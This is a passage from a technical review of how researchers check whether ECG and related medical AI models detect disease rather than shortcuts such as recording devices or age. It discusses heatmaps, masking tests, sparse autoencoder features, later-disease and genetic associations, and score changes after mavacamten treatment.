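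The repair is also linear and incomplete. A new probe could still identify the device from ECGFounder's repaired embedding, with an AUROC of 0.589 among people with the same diagnosis. The researchers regard this as acceptable because they aimed to remove only what the head relied on and leave other differences between the patients alone. Anyone who trains a new head on the repaired embedding should therefore repeat the test. Results for a frozen encoder also wouldn't carry over to a fine-tuned one.

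Reweighting also requires recordings of people with and without the disease from every machine, because it cannot make up for a group that has no recordings. If a hospital recorded every patient with heart failure on the portable machine and everyone else on the clinic's machine, nobody could tell from the data which differences in the signals came from the machine and which came from the disease. The hospital would have to record some patients on both machines, which would provide the same kind of paired data as the EEG experiment.

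The test also requires choosing a recording condition. The head on ECGFounder might pass for one pair of devices and fail for another, or rely on an electrode placement that nobody wrote down. The choice would be easier for the pooled Danish and British ECGs because a researcher could use the cohort itself as the recording condition, even though nobody knows what distinguishes the two sets of ECGs. The researcher could train a head to predict diabetes, then reverse which cohorts have the most cases.

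## Evidence from inside the model

Reversing the link between device and disease tests only a recording condition that the researcher has already thought of. Looking inside a model doesn't require guessing the condition in advance, and in principle it could show which part of a heartbeat a prediction depends on. The most common method is to draw a heatmap over the trace.

### Scoring each part of a heartbeat

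An attribution method scores each point in a recording by how much it contributed to the prediction, and software colours the trace by score to make a heatmap. In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, a network distinguished men's ECGs from women's with over 90% accuracy. Its heatmaps highlighted the downward slope of the R wave, the tall spike in the QRS complex.

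Methods differ in what they count as a contribution. Saliency measures how much the score would change if the voltage at a point changed slightly, while gradient × input multiplies that sensitivity by the voltage itself. Take a toy model that uses only two voltages, one from the QRS complex and one from the T wave (the recovery wave):

score = QRS voltage + 4 × T-wave voltage

Suppose a model's score is the voltage of the QRS complex plus four times the voltage of the T wave. If the voltages are 1.5 and 0.2 millivolts, the score is 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. Saliency assigns 1 to the QRS complex and 4 to the T wave, so its map highlights the T wave. Gradient × input assigns them 1.5 and 0.8, so its map highlights the QRS complex. Both calculations are correct, so a reader can't interpret the map without knowing which method produced it.

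Other methods compare the trace with a reference, such as a flat line. GradCAM uses the activity of a late layer of the network, which produces a coarser map.

### Twelve methods on the same heartbeats

In *Signal or noise*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested 12 attribution methods on networks that diagnose ECGs. They had 873,710 recordings from one Dutch hospital, each reduced from a ten-second trace to a median beat, which represents a typical heartbeat. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

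The test of clarity was whether the ten networks for a diagnosis produced similar heatmaps. The average correlation between heatmaps was 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages saliency over several noisy copies of the trace, and 0.29 for Guided GradCAM. Most other methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65.

They measured faithfulness in two ways. First, they replaced the weights of a network that detects atrial fibrillation with random numbers, layer by layer. A heatmap that reflects what the network learned should lose all resemblance to the original. Second, they altered the 1% of points that a method ranked highest, then the next 1%, until they had altered 30% of the beat. If the network relies on those points, its AUROC should fall quickly.

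| Method | Resemblance disappears with random weights | AUROC after altering 30% of the beat |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | No | About 0.50 |
| Saliency | No | About 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | Yes | About 0.65 |
| DeepLiftSHAP | Yes | About 0.65 |
| GradCAM | Yes | 0.92 |

No method did well on every test. SmoothGrad was the most consistent and found the points the networks depended on most, but its maps still somewhat resembled the originals after the networks' weights were randomized. Some of its consistency may therefore come from the shape of the ECG rather than from anything the networks learned. Gradient × input and DeepLiftSHAP had the best combined results on the two faithfulness tests. GradCAM was the worst at finding the points that mattered, and a version of it produced the R-wave finding about men and women.

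The clarity test is hard to interpret because two networks can make the same diagnosis from different parts of the beat, in which case their heatmaps would differ even if both were accurate. Whether or not the heatmaps are accurate, one network's heatmap is weak evidence about how a disease affects the ECG.

The alteration test is easier to judge against a random baseline, which *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* includes. Removing the top-ranked 20% of points lowered the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for a random ranking. The QRS complex received 61.4% of the attribution and the flat stretches between waves 4.7%, which is roughly what a cardiologist would expect for rhythm disorders.

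### The right wave for the wrong reason

A heatmap shows which part of a signal matters to a model's prediction, but not which feature of that part the model uses. Arends and colleagues point out that a highlighted T wave could mean that the network uses the wave's height, its shape or the time since the QRS complex began. Shaulian and colleagues describe heatmaps that concentrate on the recovery part of the beat in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. Both the disease and several heart drugs alter that part, so the heatmaps can't show whether the network detects the disease or its treatment.

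A recording device can alter the same part of an ECG as a disease does. For example, a portable ECG machine's filter might remove fast oscillations, which rounds off the QRS spike and widens it slightly. Slow conduction through a scarred ventricle also widens it. A heatmap would highlight the QRS complex whether the network had learned to detect the filter or the scar, and a cardiologist would probably find it reassuring in either case.

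Heatmaps are weaker evidence when researchers choose which ones to show. *Distilling knowledge from AI models used to detect heart conditions* (2026) criticises ECG research for explaining single predictions, because researchers can then pick the heatmaps that look right. It proposes explanations that cover a whole dataset instead.

### Hiding the relevant part

In a masking test, researchers hide the part of the recording that a doctor would use and check whether the model still works. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays. A network trained on whole images detected fluid around the lungs with an AUROC of 0.86 after the researchers cut the lungs out of the test images. When they left only the lungs, the network scored 0.47, no better than guessing.

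This is partly because the fluid collects at the edge of the lungs, so a precise cut may leave it in the picture. When the researchers kept a whole rectangle around the lungs, the AUROC rose to 0.91. But networks trained on images with that rectangle blacked out still scored 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for fluid. A radiology resident who examined masked images found only 2 of the 35 cases in which the lungs were missing, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

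The rest of the picture therefore contains information that predicts the diagnosis, and the 0.86 suggests that a network trained on whole images uses some of it. Heatmaps partly explained how. To detect an enlarged heart, the network used both the heart and the patient's pacemaker, if there was one. In the images without lungs, the heatmaps highlighted areas near the edge for no apparent reason.

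The same test on 1,345 photographs of the eye seemed to give a clear result. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A network that received only the disc scored 0.78. Networks trained and tested on images with the disc removed scored 0.58, or 0.44 when the removed area was a rectangle around the disc.

Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the cut-out in the images of only one group, either the healthy eyes or those with glaucoma. The smallest enlargement raised the disc-only network's AUROC to 1.0. Doctors look at the size of the pale cup inside the disc relative to the disc, and disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. So the network was using the right part of the image but responding at least partly to the wrong feature. However, the experiment changed the outline of a cut-out, and a network trained on whole photographs might respond differently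 to disc size.

For the ECG, the alteration test of Arends and colleagues resembles a masking test, but it removes the points with the highest heatmap scores, whether or not a cardiologist would consider them relevant. A direct masking test for heart failure would delete the QRS complex from every beat and retrain the network. The gap would have to be the same length in every patient, since a gap cut to fit each QRS complex would reveal its width. If the retrained network still scored well, that wouldn't prove that the network had used a shortcut, because a failing heart can also alter the T wave.

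### Models with factors that can be drawn

Some researchers build the model so that people can read it from the start. An autoencoder compresses each heartbeat into a short list of numbers, or factors, and then redraws the heartbeat from them. The variational version trains both halves together to minimise

loss = average of (original voltage − redrawn voltage)² + β × penalty

The penalty discourages the factors from carrying unnecessary information, and β sets its strength. A simple task head can then predict disease from the factors, as in *ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks* (2025).

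To find out what a factor means, a researcher changes it, holds the others still and draws the resulting heartbeats. Imagine that raising factor 3 widens the QRS complex, raising factor 7 flattens the T wave, and the head for heart failure is

log-odds = 0.8z₃ + 0.5z₇ − 2

A patient with both factors at 1 has log-odds of −0.7, or a 33% probability of heart failure. Increasing factor 3 from 1 to 2 raises the probability to 52%, and the drawing shows how the heartbeat changed. Unlike a heatmap, this explanation covers everything the head uses to make its prediction, because the head receives only the factors.

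The drawings can still mislead. If patients with wide QRS complexes were mostly recorded on the portable machine, a single factor may both widen the complex and round off its spike. Arends and colleagues note that varying a factor reveals broad trends in the data but doesn't give a causal rule.

Using readable inputs may also reduce accuracy. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) compares a newer SleepFM model with models that use 480 standard measurements from the same recordings, such as brief bursts of brain activity and changes in heart rate. Only a nonlinear model with all 480 measurements plus demographics came close to SleepFM-2, and SleepFM-2 was still more accurate at a site it had not trained on. The remaining gap could come from physiology that the 480 measurements miss, but the comparison can't identify the cause.

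Researchers can also apply the drawing method to a trained network. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (2026) generates ECGs with specific changes and examines how a network's output responds. Several of its test networks estimate known quantities, such as the height of the T wave, so researchers know in advance which change should affect the output.

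Editing the recording is the best way to separate two causes that affect the same wave. A researcher can pass a clinic recording through the portable machine's filter, which changes the signal but not the patient's heart, and see whether the heart-failure score rises. The researcher can then generate a version of the original recording with a wider QRS complex but an equally sharp spike. A network that relies on the filter's effect should respond to the first change, and one that relies on conduction should respond to the second.

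The second change is harder to make in isolation, because a generator trained on the same hospital's recordings may add some of the portable machine's noise whenever it generates a recording of a sicker heart.

### Splitting an embedding into features

Foundation models are harder to read because each number in an embedding usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once:

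embedding ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how active that feature is, which is usually zero, and b is a constant. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input, but this one has more features than the embedding has numbers, so each feature can be more specific.

*CADENCE* (Duan, Naik et al., 2026) applied the method to an ECG foundation model called CSFM. The method split CSFM's 768-number embeddings into 8,192 features, about 128 of which are active for each tenth of a second of each lead. One feature is active during premature beats from the ventricles and silent during the normal beats around them. Another responds to the long flat stretches between the beats of a slow heart and predicts which patients have a slow rhythm (AUROC 0.98).

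For 16 diagnoses, the best single feature had an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best single number in the embedding. This somewhat favours the features, because the researchers had 8,192 features to choose from but only 768 numbers in the embedding.

They also had a language model write a description of each of 1,000 features and then predict from the description where the feature would be active. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.65. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), a paper on language models, shows why such scores need a control. A good description of a feature isn't enough to show that the model learned it from data.

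Individual features also depend on chance. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan and Qiu (2026) trained 450 sparse autoencoders on six ECG foundation models, repeating each setting with three random starts. In a large US dataset, the best-matching features from different starts had an average similarity of only 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 means identical. The full sets of features overlapped more, at 0.70 to 0.78. So a second researcher would probably find much of the same information, but divided differently among the features. Single features followed clinical measurements better than random directions did, and QRS width was among the measurements they captured best.

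The decomposition also loses some of the information in the embedding. With a simple linear predictor, all the features together retained between 80% and 87% of the embedding's average correlation with the 49 clinical measurements. A shortcut could be in the information the features leave out.

### Whether changing a feature changes the prediction

Duan and colleagues then trained linear heads on the ordinary embedding and tested whether the heads relied on individual features. For each head, they found the feature that contributed most to its score, set that feature to zero in 80 patients whom the head had confidently identified, rebuilt the embedding and recalculated the score.

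| What the head predicts | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block, an electrical fault | −0.62 |
| Wide QRS complex | −0.40 |
| Age | −0.36 |
| Death within a year | −0.27 |

Removing a random feature, or one for atrial fibrillation, left the scores unchanged. Duan and colleagues conclude that single features act as functional units of the model.

Much of this result follows from how they chose the features. If a linear head gives the embedding weights w, removing feature j changes its score by

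−aⱼ(w·dⱼ)

Removing the feature that contributed most to the score had to lower the score, because the feature was selected for that contribution. The atrial fibrillation feature was selected partly because its direction was at right angles to w, which makes w·dⱼ zero, so removing it could not change the score.

The effect sizes are more informative. A 95% predicted probability of left bundle branch block would fall only to about 91% after the change, so most of the prediction must rest on other features. The result for death within a year shows that the head uses the feature, but the feature could represent heart damage, old age or the ward where staff recorded the ECG.

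A better test also measures whether altering a feature changes other properties. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) extracted features from SleepFM and two EEG models and related them to abnormality, age, sex and medication. They then altered features and compared the effect on the intended property with the effect on the others. If altering a feature for abnormal EEG also shifts the estimated age, for instance, a prediction head that uses that feature may be using age as a proxy.

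Results from hospital records are less encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) found that only 21% of features reappeared with a new random start. Altering features had a larger effect than random changes in three of four conditions, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Matching the size of the change

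Even a real effect can be misleading if one of the two changes being compared is much bigger than the other. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) measured how much the features' activity changed when they removed the alpha rhythm (8 to 12 oscillations a second) from EEG recordings, and when they instead removed an equally wide band at 30 to 34 oscillations a second. Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing alpha had 7.33 times the effect on average.

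But EEG is much stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha also changed the signal itself 3.4 to 8.3 times as much. The researchers therefore repeated the test with only part of the alpha rhythm removed. The part was

√(D for the comparison band / D for alpha)

where D is the squared change in the signal relative to its total size. If D is 0.01 for the comparison band and 0.64 for alpha, they removed an eighth of the alpha rhythm's amplitude. With the changes matched in this way, the average ratio fell to 1.42, and it was above 1 in 19 of the 27 combinations.

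The remaining effect was larger in the two EEG models (1.41 and 1.81) than in an image model included for comparison (1.02), which suggests EEG training made some difference. But the test recordings in the three datasets came from only 2, 4 and 15 people. The result also depends on how one measures the size of a change. Dividing the original effects by the energy removed gave a ratio of 0.28, which would make the comparison band more important than alpha.

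Cao and colleagues don't claim to have found an alpha feature, and they didn't test whether any prediction changed. Correcting for the amount of signal removed would also matter in a masking test on the ECG. Deleting the QRS complex removes far more signal than deleting the small P wave before it, so a bigger drop in the score wouldn't by itself show that a model relies more on the QRS complex.

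## Checks against biology outside the training labels

Biological facts that a model never received in training can give better evidence of whether its score reflects the disease than the score's dependence on the QRS complex, which doesn't settle the question. A model that detects weak pumping learns from ECGs paired with ejection fractions measured at about the same time. If it responds to damage in the heart muscle, its score should also be high in people whose pumping will weaken later. The score should be related to genes and organ measurements that matter in heart disease, and fall when a treatment helps the heart.

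Agreement with such a fact is evidence only if a model that used something else would probably have disagreed. In terms of odds,

odds after the check = odds before × P(agreement | tracks the disease) / P(agreement | uses something else)

Consider a check of whether a model's predictions match a known biological fact, which a model that tracks the disease would pass 90% of the time. Passing multiplies the odds that a model tracks the disease, rather than just estimating age, by only about 1.1 if an age estimator would pass 80% of the time, but by 9 if it would pass 10% of the time.

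### Later disease among the false alarms

The best-known detector of weak pumping passed a check of this kind. In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) used ECGs and heart ultrasound scans from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients to develop a network that detects an ejection fraction of 35% or less. On another 52,870 patients, its AUROC was 0.93. It detected 86.3% of the patients with an ejection fraction that low and raised a false alarm for 14.3% of the others.

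They also found that, among patients whose ejection fraction was normal at first, those the network had flagged later developed a low ejection fraction at 4.1 times the rate of those it had not (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). The training labels covered only current ejection fraction, so the network had not been directly trained to predict later decline. Mayo Clinic (2019) puts the ratio at about five and quotes Paul Friedman, who led the research, as suggesting that the network may reveal silent abnormalities.

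Some of the false alarms were near misses, with an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* gives their share as 59%, but its other figures imply 44%. Of the flagged patients, 35% had an ejection fraction below 35% and 63.4% had one below 50%, so 28.4 of every 65 false alarms were near misses. These patients already had a weakened heart, so a further decline would be less surprising. The ratio of 4.1 should exclude most of them because it covers people who started with a normal reading, but some may remain because a single scan can read 51% when the true figure is 46%.

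Age could also produce a higher later risk. Take again the 40-year-olds with a 2% risk of disease and the equally many 70-year-olds with a 20% risk. Suppose a detector flags 20% of the younger people and 60% of the older ones, regardless of the state of their hearts. The risk among flagged people is

(0.2 × 2% + 0.6 × 20%) / 0.8 = 15.5%

Among the rest it is 8%. Flagged people therefore fall ill 1.9 times as often, although within either age group the flag predicts nothing.

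*Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* (König, Hohenstein and colleagues, 2023) later tested a different detector at a heart centre in Leipzig and adjusted for age. Among patients whose ejection fraction was at least 50% at first, those with high scores developed weak pumping at 4.04 times the rate of the others. The odds of later weak pumping were 1.48 times as high for each one-point rise in the logarithm of the score, or 1.37 times as high after adjustment for age, sex and the first ejection fraction. About four-fifths of the association remained on a logarithmic scale, so age explains only a small part of it.

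The score still predicted individual outcomes poorly. Its AUROC for later weak pumping was 0.68, and only 9% of the people it flagged developed the condition during follow-up, which typically lasted about a year. Only 4,669 of the 31,944 patients had a second scan. Doctors usually repeat a scan for a reason, so the results may not hold for people who had only one.

König and colleagues did not adjust for other illnesses, but *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* did. All its patients had a left bundle branch block, which widens the QRS complex. Weak pumping later appeared in 38% of the patients with false alarms and 8.5% of those the detector had correctly cleared, and the association remained after adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses. Because every patient had the block, the detector can't have separated the two groups merely by finding it. But half the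 patients had less than 117 days of follow-up, so some may already have had a weakening heart that the first scan missed.

Adjustment made more difference in *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes*, which followed 1,007 patients for two years. Those with a positive result had 3.37 times the rate of serious events, mainly deaths and heart-failure admissions, before adjustment and 1.93 times after. Of the 339 people with a positive result, 84 already had a weak ventricle, so even the adjusted figure doesn't measure the risk for people whose result was a false alarm.

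Comparing an ECG model with standard risk scores gives better evidence that it detects more than age. The review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* describes a single-lead model that predicted a first hospital admission for heart failure with an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.634 and 0.668 for two standard risk scores, which include age and blood pressure. Adding the ECG result to these scores raised their C-index by 0.08 to 0.11. An estimate of age could not have done this, because the scores already include the patient's exact age. The review also reports ratios between 3.9 and 24 for new heart failure after a positive result. The ratio of 24 is very uncertain because it comes from a Brazilian cohort with only 31 new cases.

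It is less clear that the false alarms point to heart failure in particular. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reports that false alarms from many ECG models are associated with a worse outlook. People wrongly flagged for abnormal potassium, for example, are more likely to die or enter hospital. Several detectors may therefore respond to a general sign of poor health. Researchers could test this by also tracking an unrelated outcome, such as hip fracture, in flagged people. If people wrongly flagged for weak pumping later developed it at four times the usual rate but broke their hips no more often than usual, general frailty would be an unlikely explanation. If they also had three times the usual rate of hip fractures, frailty would explain much of the result.

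The original detector also did less well outside the Mayo Clinic, where Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* reports that it had an AUROC of 0.82, found 26.9% of weak ventricles and gave false alarms for 2.6% of the other people. Because the mix of alarms was so different, the later risk of people with false alarms could also differ.

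### Genes and organs

Researchers can also check whether a model's score agrees with measurements of the body that they didn't use in training. The largest example is AIRE, a family of ECG models from 2024. Its developers used 1,163,401 ECGs from 189,539 patients at a Boston hospital and trained the main model to predict when a patient would die. That model's C-index for death was 0.775 on patients outside the training data.

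The developers then ran a phenome-wide association study. They calculated scores for UK Biobank volunteers and compared the scores with more than 3,000 other measurements, after adjusting for age and sex. People with poor predicted survival tended to have a weaker and heavier left ventricle and a larger left atrium, the chamber that fills it. They also tended to smoke, drink more alcohol, and have higher blood pressure, thicker neck-artery walls and more signs of damage in the brain's white matter.

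The heart measurements fit what cardiologists would expect of an ECG model that predicts death. The wider pattern suggests that the score also reflects general health, as its developers also say. This isn't a flaw in a model that predicts death, since people die of many things, but in a model of one disease it would be a reason to check whether the model relies on a proxy.

With so many volunteers, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant. Among 42,000 people, a correlation of 0.025 would pass a significance test even after a strict correction for 3,000 comparisons, but it would account for less than a tenth of 1% of the variation in the score. The size of each correlation is therefore more informative than the number of measurements that pass the test.

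AIRE's developers also ran a genome-wide association study, which tests genetic variants one at a time. A person has zero, one or two copies of a given variant. For each variant, the researcher fits an equation of the form

score = a + βg + adjustments + error

Here g is the number of copies of the variant, β is the change in the score per copy, and a is a constant. The AIRE analysis adjusted for age, sex, height, body mass index, scanning centre and ancestry. If β is clearly different from zero, the variant or one near it on the chromosome is associated with the score.

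The study found such variants near four genes, TBX3, VGLL2, CCDC91 and KCNQ1. Earlier research had linked TBX3 to blood pressure and heart muscle mass. Genetic variation as a whole explained 8% of the variation in predicted survival. The developers call these findings hypothesis-generating because they had no second group to repeat the study in and most of the volunteers had European ancestry.

A person's genes are fixed at conception, so the choice of ECG machine or a doctor's referral cannot change them. If the score is associated with a gene, it therefore reflects some inherited biology, provided the adjustments have removed differences in ancestry between recording centres. But that biology need not be part of the disease. KCNQ1 encodes a potassium channel that helps heart cells recover after each beat, so a variant near it can change the timing of the recovery wave. Any score that uses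 this timing could be associated with KCNQ1, even if the timing is harmless in most people.

A useful control would be a copy of the model trained on shuffled labels. Its score would still depend on the ECG, whose shape is partly inherited, so the score could also have genetic associations. Associations that appear only with the true labels would be better evidence that the model has learned about disease.

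Other ECG models show why this control matters. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the prediction of future type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes an AIRE model for diabetes. Genetic variation explained 10.5% of the variation in its score, which was related to blood sugar and blood fats, as a diabetes score should be. But the variants were near CASQ2, TBX3, NOS1AP, TKT, VGLL2 and PRDM6, several of which are better known for their effects on the heart or the ECG than for diabetes. TCF7L2, the gene with the best-known common variant for type 2 diabetes, is not among them. TBX3 and VGLL2 also appear in the results for the mortality model, and earlier research had linked both to the gap between a person's ECG-estimated age and real age. The same genes may appear for models with different targets because they affect the ECG, which all the models take as input.

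A more demanding check is genetic correlation, which measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far the genetic variants that affect a score also affect the trait it is supposed to represent. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* compared ECG estimates of the left atrium with direct MRI measurements. The genetic correlations were 0.34 for the atrium's maximum volume, 0.47 for its minimum volume and 0.62 for the share of blood it empties. Squaring these figures gives the share of genetic variation the two have in common, 12% to 38%. The ECG estimates also had different genetic relationships with risk factors and diseases than the MRI measurements did, so they partly measure something in the trace other than the atrium.

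Adjusting for age and body size removes the most obvious alternative explanations. *Artificial intelligence−enhanced electrocardiography for hypertension* predicted each person's score from age, sex, height, weight and body surface area, subtracted that prediction from the actual score, and compared the difference with other measurements. Suppose men of 60 with a certain build have an average score of 0.40, and one of them has a score of 0.55. The analysis uses the extra 0.15. This removes the effect of his age in years, but the difference could still reflect a heart that looks older than he is.

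### Heart age from a smartwatch

The gap between a person's apparent and real age can itself contain information about disease. Xie, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Smartwatch Photoplethysmography-Derived Heart Age via ECG-Guided Cross-Modal Pretraining as a Digital Biomarker*, trained a network to estimate age from the pulse wave at the wrist. They pretrained it on paired ECG and pulse-wave recordings from 536,287 smartwatch users, so that it could learn from the ECG but later work without one. Its average error was 5.9 years in one outside group and 4.3 years in another. They then calculated

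heart age gap = estimated age − actual age

In the first outside group, of 560 people, the researchers compared the gap with arterial stiffness, measured by how fast the pulse travels from the neck to the groin. A stiffer artery carries the pulse faster and returns its reflections sooner, which changes the shape of the wave at the wrist. After adjustment for actual age, the gap and pulse speed correlated at 0.26, so the gap accounted for about 7% of the variation in pulse speed that age did not explain. In a model that also included sex and body mass index, each extra year of gap went with a pulse 0.062 metres per second faster, compared with 0.106 for each year of actual age.

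The second outside group had 1,095 people, whose blood pressure the researchers monitored at home. High blood pressure affected 21% of the quarter with the lowest gaps and 54% of the quarter with the highest. Among people under 30, it affected 7.2% of those whose adjusted gap was zero or below and 48.0% of those with a gap of more than four years.

This network was trained only to predict age, without labels for stiffness or blood pressure, yet it passed a biological check. A model trained on a proxy can therefore pass such a check. Adjusting for age in years may not separate ageing from disease, because the network's errors in predicting age contained some of the information about arteries.

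Xie and colleagues measured the pulse wave and blood pressure over the same period, so they can't tell whether a high gap comes before hypertension. The people whose ages they used to train the network were 32 on average, and only 11.2% were women. After adjustment for age and other factors, people in the second-lowest quarter of the gap had almost the same odds of hypertension as those in the lowest, and the odds were higher only in the upper half.

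AIRE's mortality score overlaps with ECG-estimated age but also contains other information that helps predict death. Its developers compared the two in a large group of Brazilian primary-care patients, where predicted survival had a correlation of −0.60 with ECG age and −0.50 with actual age. In models that adjusted for age and sex, AIRE predicted death better than ECG age did, with a C-index of 0.823 against 0.806. The difference was larger in patients with Chagas disease, an infection that damages the heart (0.788 against 0.715).

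### Treating the heart and repeating the ECG

These comparisons are between different people, who differ in many ways. When doctors treat a person's heart disease and then record the same person again, the treatment has changed the heart while most other things have stayed the same. Treatment is therefore closer than the other checks to the interventions Woodward uses to define causes.

The best evidence of this kind concerns hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an often inherited thickening of the heart muscle. In the obstructive form, a narrowing makes it hard for blood to leave the left ventricle. Doctors measure the obstruction by the pressure difference across it, called the gradient. Mavacamten, a drug that makes the heart contract less forcefully, lowers this gradient.

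Siontis, Abreau and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Level Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography in Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, followed the scores of two detectors during treatment, one from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and one from the Mayo Clinic. The data were 216 repeat ECGs from the extension of an early mavacamten trial, according to the review *Artificial intelligence applications in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*. The average score fell from 0.70 to 0.35 with the UCSF detector and from 0.80 to 0.45 with the Mayo detector.

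The gradient after exercise followed the scores more closely than any other measurement the researchers tracked. The slope was 0.70 for the UCSF detector (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.96) and 0.40 for the Mayo detector (0.11 to 0.68). Because two teams developed the detectors separately, a quirk in one hospital's training data is unlikely to explain both results. UCSF Health's *Using AI in Electrocardiogram Analysis Can Improve Diagnosis and Treatment* says the researchers wanted further studies before anyone used such scores to guide treatment.

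Suppah, Roehl and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in 16 Mayo Clinic patients who took mavacamten for 12 weeks, and applied three detectors to the same ECGs (*Assessment of Positive Cardiac Remodeling in Hypertrophic Obstructive Cardiomyopathy*).

| Measurement, median | Before treatment | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Score for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy | 71.65% | 6.76% |
| Score for atrial fibrillation | 14.14% | 9.66% |
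| Score for an ejection fraction below 35% | 0.70% | 1.15% (no significant change) |
| Gradient, mmHg | 72.5 | 36.5 |

The difference between the scores is useful evidence because a general change, such as in the placement of the electrodes, might have moved all three. There was no reason to expect a large change in the score for a low ejection fraction, because in *Mavacamten Short-Term Hemodynamic, Functional, and Electrocardiographic Outcomes*, treatment lowered the average ejection fraction only from 72% to 66.4% over three months, which is still normal.

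But scores varied widely between patients. After treatment, the middle half of the scores for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy spanned 86 percentage points. Because no score can be below zero, at least a quarter of the patients must still have had scores of about 86% or more. The medians can't show whether these were the patients whose obstruction persisted.

### What the fall in the score measures

All 16 patients still had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy after 12 weeks. In *Mavacamten Short-Term Hemodynamic, Functional, and Electrocardiographic Outcomes*, the wall between the ventricles barely thinned over six months, from 18.2 to 17.9 millimetres, while the gradient at rest fell steeply. A score that drops to 7% is therefore wrong as a diagnosis, although it may be a good measure of how the heart is working. The detectors seem to respond more to an effect of the disease that treatment can reverse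 than to the thickened muscle that defines it.

Suppah and colleagues found the most striking ECG changes in the part of the beat where the ventricles recover, the same part that heatmaps had highlighted for their detector. They attribute the change to relief of the obstruction, but the drug acts on muscle throughout the heart and could alter the recovery wave in other ways. *Real-world experience in initiation of treatment with the selective cardiomyosin inhibitor mavacamten* also reports changes in ordinary ECG measurements among 15 treated patients.

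The correlation between the score and the gradient doesn't fully separate these explanations. Suppose three patients each start with a score of 0.8 and a gradient of 80 mmHg. On the drug, all three scores fall to 0.4, while the gradients fall to 20 and 50 in two patients and stay at 80 in the third. Across the six recordings, the score and the gradient have a correlation of 0.65, even though the score fell just as much in the patient whose gradient didn't change. To separate the explanations, researchers have to test whether treated patients with larger drops in gradient also have larger drops in score.

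Doctors can also relieve the obstruction without the drug, by cutting away part of the thickened wall or destroying part of it with alcohol. One team applied a detector to ECGs from 315 patients who had one of these procedures at three US health systems, and to ECGs from patients taking mavacamten. The effects of the procedures and the drug on the ECG differed measurably. A score that depended only on the obstruction should have responded the same way to equal relief. But the procedures can damage the heart's conduction system, which also changes the ECG, so the difference doesn't show that the drug's own effect on the ECG explains the earlier results.

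Dialysis could provide a cleaner test for ECG-based potassium detectors, because it lowers potassium within hours and a blood test can confirm the change. But it also removes fluid, which makes the ECG waves taller. Researchers would therefore have to compare patients who lost similar amounts of fluid but different amounts of potassium.

### Which explanations each check excludes

The table considers whether something other than the disease could produce a positive result by itself.

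| Other explanation | Score falls after treatment | Later disease, adjusted for age and known illnesses | Association with genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | No | Unlikely | No |
| The recording machine | No, if it stays the same | Yes | Unlikely |
| General poor health | Possible, if treatment improves it | Yes, if the records miss it | Yes |
| A harmless inherited feature of the ECG | No | Unlikely | Yes |
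| A drug's effect on the ECG | Yes | Yes, if patients already take it | Unlikely |

A fall in the model's score after treatment rules out more alternative explanations than the other checks do, because over twelve weeks a patient's age barely changes and their sex, anatomy and genes stay the same. The main doubts are whether the score tracks the disease or one of its later effects, and whether the drug changes the physiological signals directly, apart from its effect on the disease.

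The second check is whether people the model falsely flagged later develop the disease. This connects the score with the illness itself, which a genetic association need not do, but a model that relies on a shortcut can also pass. For example, a model that only detects the emergency ward's portable machine would pass because that ward's patients are more likely than others to develop heart failure in the next few years, including those with a normal scan today. Adjusting for diagnoses already in the records removes only part of this difference.

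Genetic associations are good evidence that a score isn't entirely an artefact of the equipment, but of these checks they rule out the fewest explanations for how a model predicts disease. If 8% of the variation in a score comes from genes, the other 92% could come from age, illness, the machine or chance. A model's score could therefore have convincing genetic associations even if the model depends heavily on a shortcut.

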